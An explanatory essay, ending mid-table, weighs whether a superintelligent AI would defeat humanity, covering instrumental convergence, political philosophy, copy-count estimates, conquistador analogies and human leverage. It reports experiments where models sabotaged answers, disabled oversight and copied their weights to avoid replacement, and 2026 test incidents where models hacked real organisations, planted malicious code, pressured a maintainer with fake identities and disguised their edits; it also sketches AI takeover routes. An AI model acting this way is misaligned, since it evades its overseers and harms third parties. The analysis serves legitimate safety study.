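# Whether superintelligent AI would win a power struggle with humanity

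## What a pure power struggle between humans and AI would be

A pure power struggle between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest for control in which no law, trade or shared values restrain either side, so the outcome depends on what each can do to the other. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. Many people assume humans would lose such a contest, while others doubt it would ever happen.

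No superintelligence exists in December 2026, but the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long chains of actions towards a goal. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein note that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged one of its models, Mythos, too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for public release. They also cite a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, who on average saw about a 19 percent chance that humans would fail to control future AI and that this would lead to extinction or something comparably bad.

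### The argument in four steps

The case that humans would lose can be put in four steps, each open to challenge.

1. A superintelligent AI has aims that conflict with human aims. Could its makers give it aims that humans share, or decline to build it?
2. No law, trade or shared value restrains either side, so force decides. Could the two sides settle instead, or would one of them strike first? Could legal rights, commerce or rival AIs keep the peace?
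3. The AI is the stronger side. How much strength would intelligence, speed and numbers give it, and how far would it still depend on humans who can refuse to help or fight back?
4. Therefore the AI prevails. Would it spare the humans it had beaten?

Even if the first three steps hold, they make the fourth very likely but not certain, because the stronger side sometimes loses. An AI victory also would not by itself determine what happens to the humans who lost.

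The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a longer and better-known version, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity has no power left. That will be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The four-step argument skips the first half of this chain and starts with an AI already built and opposed to humans, which makes the contest easier to study but leaves out how much has to go wrong beforehand.

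### What counts as a takeover

A takeover happens when an AI, or several AIs acting together, seize control from humans against their will. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes this from two other ways people could lose power because of AI. First, a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else. For example, a general whose drones obey only him has taken power from the public, but a human still rules. Second, people might use AI systems in so many places that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or steer, even though no system ever tried to seize power. Both may be as serious as takeover, but neither is a contest between humans and an AI.

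The first distinction is not always clear. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two hostile groups each built an AI that faithfully served that group's narrow interests, the AIs would also be in conflict, even though both had exactly the goals their makers intended.

Takeovers could also differ in what humans lose. Bales describes three kinds of loss: domination, in which AI systems wield illegitimate power over what people do; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, from finding food and shelter to forming friendships; and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. One loss can occur without the others. For example, people might live comfortably and run their own daily lives while AI systems made every decision about society's direction. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI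 systems to become extremely powerful, and regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

### Why an AI might seek power

Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and other humans do not want. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Engineers reward some of a modern AI system's behaviour during training, and those rewards shape whatever goals it ends up with. Engineers do not write the goals in directly. Salib and Goldstein describe a system that engineers trained to steer a boat in the video game CoastRunners, rewarding it for hitting balloons along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same balloons over and over.

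The fear of a power struggle depends partly on instrumental convergence, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. He argued that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, and probably won't if someone rewrites its goals so that it no longer cares about coffee. Money, computing power and information help with almost any project. An agent that reasons well about means and ends therefore has some reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody built it to want either.

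Some of this behaviour has already appeared in experiments. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models put deliberate mistakes in their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms that oversaw them, and copied what looked like their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The researchers had designed these situations to see whether such behaviour would emerge, so the studies show that it can happen but not how often it would.

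*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states the general claim mathematically. Tarsney represents an agent's future as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A utility function u represents the agent's goals by giving each outcome a score between 0 and 1. From the start of any tree t, the agent can choose among gambles over outcomes, and u(t) is the expected score of the best one. An agent facing several branches takes the one with the highest u(t). Tarsney draws u at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other, to express complete ignorance about the agent's goals.

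A small example shows why agents in this setting tend to favour power. Suppose an agent must choose between a branch that keeps two outcomes open and a branch that leads only to a third. The second branch resembles being switched off. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will choose the branch with two outcomes with probability 2/3.

Real choices rarely include an option that clearly gives an agent more power whatever its goals are. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. If one option brings money and another brings secrecy, which gives the agent more power may depend on what it wants, and then we can't use instrumental convergence to predict its choice. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring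 about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was. Unfortunately, a superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to have that opportunity.

The main doubt is whether an AI would seize power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the fear of catastrophe, and the usual arguments mostly support the first. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might have scruples too. An AI that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless.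 To be dangerous in the relevant way, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the gain outweighed the harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that showing AIs tend to avoid shutdown is not enough, because the argument for catastrophe depends on them avoiding it in the situations where their actions would lead to one.

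This is a real gap in the argument, but Thorstad's evidence that current systems have the necessary scruples is thinner. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan in a hypothetical question, but not how it would act with a real task and real tools. A far more capable successor might behave differently again.

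### What power politics teaches about unequal sides

Suppose an AI has aims opposed to humanity's and few scruples. Step 2 of the argument assumes that nothing else restrains it either. People thought about that condition long before computers existed, and the most famous account is by the Greek historian Thucydides. In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians sent 38 ships and more than three thousand soldiers to Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised and that had tried to stay neutral. Before attacking, they sent envoys to demand submission. The envoys declined to discuss whether the demand was just, telling the Melians that justice is a question only between equals in power and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

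The Melians tried nearly everything a weak side can try. They argued that a custom of fair dealing would protect Athens too if it fell, and they offered friendly neutrality. They warned that an attack would turn other neutral states into enemies. They also said that luck might favour them and that Sparta would come to their aid. The Athenians replied that their subjects would see a neutral Melos as proof of Athenian weakness, that hope ruins people who stake everything on it, and that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. The Melians refused to submit. They broke into the Athenian siege lines twice, then surrendered the following winter, partly because of treachery inside the town. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves.

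The Athenians would have preferred a deal. Melos could have kept its land and paid tribute, and the envoys said openly that Athens would gain by not destroying it. They also worried about how their conduct would look to their other subjects. An AI that had no use for tribute would lack Athens's reason to offer terms, and if it had no subjects to impress, it would also lack Athens's reason to make an example of anyone.

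Scholars of international relations call this outlook realism. Realists explain war and peace mainly by the relative power of the parties, and less by law or the character of leaders. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein places his analysis of AI in this tradition, partly because nobody can predict much about the motives of particular leaders.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the opposite assumption, that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind, because practical judgement comes from experience, and people who spend equal time and effort on something gain equal experience of it.

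This equality leads to conflict, because people of similar ability have similar hopes, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Each then has reason to fear the other and to attack first. Without a power above them all, they live in a state of war, by which Hobbes meant a known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. Nothing in that state is unjust, since there is no law to break. People escape it by agreeing to give up the liberty to do as they like to each other, provided that the others do the same, and by together setting up an authority strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

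They accept this arrangement because none of them is strong enough to do without it. Hobbes considers an exception in chapter 31 of the same book, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. If any man had had "power irresistible", there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, but a superintelligence might fit the description better than any human tyrant has. A tyrant has to sleep and can be killed by one assassin, while software can run as many copies in many places, so destroying one leaves the others. Human plots and alliances depend on secrecy and coordination, which a much better strategist might detect and break up. An AI that thought faster than humans and worked around the clock would also gain more experience in the same time. Such an AI would not need a common authority to keep it safe, and humans could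 not force one on it.

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considers the same idea from the stronger side's point of view. He imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel the effects of their resentment. Common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us and they could own nothing against our will, because rules of justice arise from their usefulness to the parties and we would gain nothing by observing them. The creatures' only protection would be "our compassion and kindness", and humans would be in the same position in a struggle with a superintelligence.

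Hume's examples make that protection look unreliable. He mentions animals, and then the Europeans who colonised America. Their great superiority tempted them to imagine that they were in the same position towards the native peoples as humans are in towards animals, and they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His last example is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. Though weaker in a direct fight, women could commonly break up the men's alliance by winning over some of its members. The philosopher Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, objects that the powerless may still benefit from rules they had no part in making, as children do. On her most charitable reading, Hume claims only that the weak cannot depend on such rules, which is still reason to worry if their safety rests on the kindness of a stronger party.

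Salib and Goldstein argue that a pure power struggle is closer than it looks, even in a world with courts and police. They call the present legal position of AI a "state of nature". An AI system has no legal rights or duties of its own. It is property that its owner may alter or delete, and the authorities would support the owner if the AI resisted. A misaligned AI that expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose by breaking the law, so the threat of punishment does little to deter it.

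### Three levels of AI power

How far these old texts apply depends on how strong the AI is. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels, which are easier to compare using w, the probability that the AI would win a fight with humanity.

| Level | What the AI could do | Chance that the AI wins (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | Humans can reliably control it, however sharply its aims conflict with theirs | Close to 0 |
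| Moderate power | It might escape or defeat human control, but might also lose | Well away from both 0 and 1 |
| High power | It could reliably overpower humanity | Close to 1 |

Salib and Goldstein place the AI systems of early 2026 at the low level because people could still turn them off. They expect the moderate level to cover a very wide range around human ability and to last for some time. An AI could reach it while still less intelligent than people, since software can copy itself instantly and work without rest.

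Strategy matters most at this middle level, where each side can hurt the other and neither can be sure of winning. The AI has to weigh the chance of freedom against the risk of destruction, and humans have to guess how it will weigh them. Hobbes's account of mutual fear also fits this level best, because the two sides are close enough in strength to fear each other. A low-power AI can do little about human decisions, so its owners need not ask how it will respond. At the high level, humans' choices hardly matter. Goldstein compares conflict at that level to people stepping on ant-hills. Nobody needs a theory of war to explain that, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards zero as the gap in power grows.

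The levels measure power rather than intelligence. Salib and Goldstein think even some superintelligent systems might belong in the middle, because they could keep benefiting from human labour long after surpassing humans in ability. A highly intelligent system still has reason to be careful with people if it needs them to maintain its hardware and they have some chance of stopping it.

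## How intelligence, speed and numbers could make an AI stronger

There are two arguments that capable AI could become powerful. The first is that an AI could win because it is far cleverer than any human. The second is that AIs no cleverer than a skilled professional could together rival humanity if there were enough of them. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

### A better mind

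Chimpanzees are stronger than humans for their size, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, attributes this power to intelligence, which it defines as any trait that helps in making effective decisions. If all the world's chimpanzees banded together against an equal number of humans, the humans would still win. A superintelligence might have the same advantage over humans.

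Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the best-known version of this argument in the chapter *We'd Lose* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Elsewhere in the book they tell a parable, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes at length. Two million years ago, gods are playing a game in which each sponsors a family of species, and the god of the apes announces that it has nearly won. The other gods can't see how, since apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god adds that nobody can think their way into orbit, because nothing in an ape's metabolism makes rocket fuel. The other gods were looking for strength in the apes' bodies, but it would come from tools that no ape had yet made. People who ask how software without a body could hurt anyone may be making the same mistake.

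In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) explains why they expect humans to lose. They compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". A superintelligence could find strategies that depend on science humans don't yet have. It could hold more in memory than any person, copy itself within minutes and avoid some human reasoning errors. It could also think much faster, because the switches in a computer chip flip far more quickly than neurons fire. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do almost three years of thinking in a day.

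None of this explains how the AI would win, and AISafety.info argues that we shouldn't expect to know. Someone who plays chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can be confident of losing without being able to predict his moves, and anyone who could predict them would be as good as he is. This is a fair reply to people who won't worry until they see a detailed plan, but it makes the argument hard to test. The argument also applies only where there are many possible strategies. Carlsen has no advantage at noughts and crosses, because any careful player can force a draw. Much of the disagreement is about whether a struggle between humans and AI would be more like chess, which depends on how many ways there are to use intelligence to overpower an opponent.

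In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the end point of this argument a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for an agent to completely dominate all its rivals. In the terms of the previous section, w would be close to 1 even if everyone else fought on the same side. The advantage depends on the size of the lead, so a superintelligence surrounded by near equals would not have it, while a less impressive system might if its rivals were far enough behind. Bostrom lists several "cognitive superpowers" that could produce the lead, including hacking, persuasion, strategy and skill at designing better AI. An AI with only the last of these could use it to acquire the others.

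Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that individual intelligence explains humanity's success. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Nearly all of Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made and shared over thousands of years, and from institutions that let strangers work together. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant scientist, worked on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person might resemble another von Neumann, and people who expect it to invent superweapons by itself may be attributing to one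 mind what takes a whole society.

This is a good objection to the chimpanzee comparison, but it gives less reason to think humans would win than it seems to. An AI would not start in Alice's position, because it could read most of what people have written. Grace herself suspects that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her point is stronger against a single, slightly superhuman AI than against a large number of AIs, because if power comes from having a society's worth of minds, an AI could gain it by becoming that many minds.

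### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes that argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working from a computer can do, and nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one would already have the computers to run an enormous number of copies.

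Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. Training would take 10³⁰ operations (elementary calculations on a chip), and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 320 million years, or 320 million copies for one year. A workforce of 320 million would be more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

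Karnofsky set this example in about 2036, and the table below repeats the calculation with rough guesses for late 2026. The guesses are that the largest training runs take about 10²⁷ operations and that the world has the equivalent of 30 million advanced AI chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and an average speed of a third of that.

| Computing power | Operations to run one copy | Copies |
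|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, about 2036: 10³⁰ operations | 10¹⁴ a second | About 320 million for one year |
| A large training run in 2026: 10²⁷ operations | 10¹⁴ a second | About 320,000 for one year |
| All the world's AI chips in 2026: 10²² operations a second | 10¹⁴ a second | About 100 million at any one time |

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI model still looks reasonable for 2026. A language model performs roughly two operations for each parameter it uses to produce a token. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second therefore needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same computing power could run ten times as many copies of a model a tenth of that size.

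The computing power used for one 2026 training run would therefore give its owner a workforce the size of a very large company's, which is too small to match a nation's. Karnofsky's headline number depends on a training run a thousand times bigger. To reach 100 million copies in 2026, an AI would have to control nearly all the world's AI chips, which belong to many different owners and are already used for other work. These conclusions would hold even if the guesses behind the table were wrong by a factor of three.

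A count of copies is also a crude measure of strength. It understates an AI's strength in one way, because a copy that never stops works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. But it overstates that strength in other ways. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a million of them may all miss what a varied group of people would notice. Karnofsky also assumes AIs that match people at everything a person can do from a desk, and the systems of 2026 don't yet do so. Grace adds that the number of AIs matters less than how much of their thinking serves their own aims. A hundred million copies that spend their days answering customers' questions would add little to the AI's side in a power struggle.

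Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow once the first ones exist. They could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. He also suggests that the world might be no safer if cautious humans ran very few human-level AIs. He describes that situation, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because any AI that escaped would have vast amounts of computing power available to it.

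Karnofsky argues that software could be dangerous without a body by asking us to imagine a population of highly skilled humans, about as large as our own, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry, even though they could never come here. The comparison is persuasive about why numbers matter, but it leaves out that the AIs would be running on computers that humans own and can switch off. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way round that problem, and much of his argument depends on whether he is right about this.

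### Breaking into computers

An AI could turn its intelligence into force only by using it to gain money, machines, weapons or people who will act on its behalf. There is more evidence for hacking than for other ways of doing this, because AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests in 2026.

Anthropic disclosed three of its own cases in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and added a fourth in a fuller assessment in September. In each test, the company asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

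In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. A third broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued.

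The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. It had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

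In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project, to which anyone may propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

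These incidents show that a 2026 model can plan and carry out an attack over many hours without human help, and that some real organisations are vulnerable to such attacks. They also show that AI systems can combine their efforts without anyone arranging it. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs coordinating on a vastly larger scale. Anthropic found no coordination in its own four cases, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

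The incidents are weak evidence of how an attempted takeover would go. The models were trying to solve a puzzle and showed no sign of seeking power, so their failures are little guide to what they could do if they did seek it. Their successes may be just as misleading, because breaking into a database is much easier than holding on to a computer whose owner knows about the intruder and can unplug it. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its first alert, although it had no monitoring designed for this kind of behaviour.

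Much of the evidence is also about how willing a model is to attack rather than how strong it is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A more capable model can therefore be less willing to attack, so a low rate of attacks doesn't show that a model is weak.

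### Research, money and allies

New technology would be the most dramatic source of strength, and it is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. At the start of the story, it can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But skill at proving theorems is weak evidence that an AI could do the rest, because mathematics requires almost nothing but thinking, while most sciences also require waiting for physical processes such as cell growth.

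Kraus argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, and that nobody knows how far intelligence could reduce the need for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would rely on simulations and learn more from data that humans already have. They say it would also leave wide margins for error where it was unsure, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

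Thinking speed helps an AI less when it has to run physical experiments. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a week-long experiment would feel like a wait of about 19 years. It could use that time to plan the next experiment carefully, but it could not shorten the week. The need for experiments therefore slows the development of new weapons and medicines much more than it slows hacking or persuasion. If an AI did win quickly, it would probably use technology that already exists.

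Money would buy much of that technology. AISafety.info mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without ever showing they were human. An AI might also trade in financial markets or sell its work. So far the evidence is much more modest. Anthropic found that during the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but failed to get any. It found a free workaround instead. More generally, Grace notes that the owners of AI systems normally keep whatever the systems earn. A very productive AI may make its owner rich and gain nothing for itself, unless it steals the money or persuades someone to hold it on its behalf.

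Persuasion is harder to judge. AISafety.info suggests that a superintelligence could build very good models of how particular people think, then charm, deceive or frighten them. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect AI to do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The attempt AISI recorded was crude and failed against a single careful volunteer. Still, an AI that can copy itself doesn't need to win over everyone it talks to. If it approached a hundred million people and one in ten thousand agreed to help, it would have ten thousand helpers.

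An AI might not need to deceive people to get their help. Karnofsky imagines AIs sincerely telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better. Helpers could rent computers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only an ordinary business. Karnofsky thinks even a modest amount of property that humans could not shut down might hold a huge population of AIs, which could then earn money and develop weapons. No one has seen anything like this happen, but human criminals and rebels have done each part of it, so the AI would not need any ability that people lack.

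People might also hand over power without being persuaded. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Firms would give AI systems a larger part in their decisions, and armies might let them operate drones and aircraft. AIs seeking control would have good reason to behave well in the meantime, much as revolutionaries wait until they can rise together instead of attacking a government alone. Firms already give AI agents long tasks and access to their systems. It is still conjecture whether armies will give them independent control of large forces, and whether AIs could agree on a revolt without humans noticing. This route would require the least intelligence from the AI, because humans would already have given it control of weapons.

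### Why intelligence may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think this discussion overrates intelligence. They are more concerned with power, meaning the ability to change the world, which humans have mainly because of their technology. In their view, an intelligent AI gains power only if people connect it to something, and people can decide how much power it gets. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to make those decisions well.

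Grace offers everyday evidence for the same view. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Americans with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might start with none of them. She knows of no reason to think an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh all the others.

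One objection to judging the value of intelligence by comparing people is that people are too alike. If everyone's intelligence falls within a narrow band, other advantages will seem more important. Grace responds with the example of chess ratings. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Humans therefore differ from each other a lot, at least at chess. But the example also supports the view that greater intelligence could be decisive, since a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent loses practically every game. Money and friends don't help in a chess game, so how much intelligence would help in another contest depends on how closely that contest resembles a game of skill.

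Corporations are a better test than individual people. Grace rewrites the argument for AI catastrophe with the word "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still holds. Large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do far more than any one person. They cause real problems, but humans have kept those problems under control. So an agent can be far more capable than an individual and still be a long way from taking over the world.

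The example of corporations is less reassuring about AI, because a corporation consists of people, who can leak its plans, refuse its orders or resign. A population of AIs might have no such members.

Greater intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and some tasks have very little of it. Forks, for example, are already about as good as they can be. Weather is so chaotic that even a superb forecaster probably couldn't see much further ahead than people do now. If politics and war are as unpredictable as the weather, a superintelligence's cleverest plans would soon go wrong, and simple plans would do nearly as well. But a fighter only needs to be better than the opponent, not close to perfect. Grace recognises this, and lists competitive tasks among those where AI could probably beat humans. Unpredictability would protect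 humans mainly by giving them a chance of getting lucky, which keeps w below 1 but doesn't necessarily make it small.

Humans would also be more capable than they are today, because they would have better AI tools. Grace says the right comparison is between AI agents and humans who have the best available AI tools. An AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used an image generator. She expects the gap to stay widest in quick exchanges, where consulting a tool takes too long, and to be smaller in large projects such as scientific research. If she is right, AI tools would help humans more in a struggle that lasts for years than in one that ends within hours.

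### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, thinks history shows that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined, contrary to what many people assume. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he returns to his earlier argument about three early sixteenth-century conquerors.

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook. Two years later he had taken Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec Empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. Their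 weapons did not make their men invincible, and each had at most a tiny fraction of his opponents' resources. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they had a moderate lead in technology and better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes the better strategy and diplomacy partly to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had conquered distant places before and the people they attacked had never faced such invaders.

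The main objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox swept through Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy in the city's fall. An epidemic had probably also reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and they had just fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, the remaining tenth would still have been far larger than the Spanish force. His critics answer that a society that loses so many people loses more than a proportionate share of its power, because its chain of command collapses too. They seem right, since an army that has lost its commanders and its food supply may have much less than a tenth of its former strength.

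Afonso's case avoids this problem, since disease gave the Portuguese no special advantage in Asia. But he won less, taking ports, which ships armed with cannon could attack and resupply, and leaving the great inland empires alone. He failed to capture Aden in 1513. Other expeditions ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez led about three hundred men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Spanish Mexico. Anyone who looks only at the famous conquests will overestimate how often a small force wins.

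Still, the cases show that a force can win without being stronger than all its opponents combined, because its opponents may never fight together. Cortés had tens of thousands of native allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. Without them, his six hundred men would almost certainly have died. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for helping him, but after the war the Spanish ruled Mexico.

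Kokotajlo suggests from this that an AI takeover might involve some humans with AI advisers fighting other humans and winning, rather than machines fighting humanity. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers, having used the people who obeyed them to suppress those who did not. An AI that took this route would need a divided humanity and many people willing to help it, but not superweapons or 320 million copies.

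## What an AI needs from humans and how humans could fight back

Cortés's native allies gave him food, shelter and soldiers. An AI trying to take power would also depend on people, at least at first, so humans could put pressure on it by withholding what it needs or damaging what it has. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) measures both effects as shares of the AI's output, meaning how much of its goals it achieves.

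The first share is the output that humans could withhold by refusing to cooperate. It equals 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce if every human stopped cooperating. The second share, c, is the fraction that humans could destroy in a fight. Suppose an AI could keep up 30 percent of its output with no human help, and humans could destroy two-thirds of that, or 20 percent of the original output. Then θ is 0.3, c is 0.2, and human leverage is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the AI needed no human help, θ would be 1 and human leverage would equal c. Whether a given amount of leverage protects people also depends on how large a share of the world's resources they need to live well.

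Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. The damage humans can do matters less mostly because of scale. Destroying ten data centres would cripple an AI that ran on twenty but barely affect one that ran on ten thousand. The claim that AI will depend less on humans is a prediction about technology, and assessing it starts with what AI systems need today.

### What AI systems still need people for

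AI runs on chips, and making the best ones takes skilled people at many stages. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Each has about 100,000 parts, and ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories to maintain them. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. An AI that seized one of TSMC's factories would lack the people who know how to run it.

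It could manage without new chips for years, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model on 16,384 chips. Unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and only three required substantial work by people. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty chips. Even if none of those chips could be repaired, only about 6 percent of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, and an AI that never replaced any would still have half of them after eleven years.

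Electricity is a more urgent problem. Power stations need fuel and staff, and somebody has to repair the lines after a storm. Data centres have diesel generators but usually keep only a few days' fuel. The table gives rough estimates, for late 2026, of how soon an AI would have problems if people stopped working.

| What the AI needs | What people still do | How soon the AI would suffer without them |
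|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run power stations, repair lines | Days to weeks, or much longer if it had its own solar panels and batteries |
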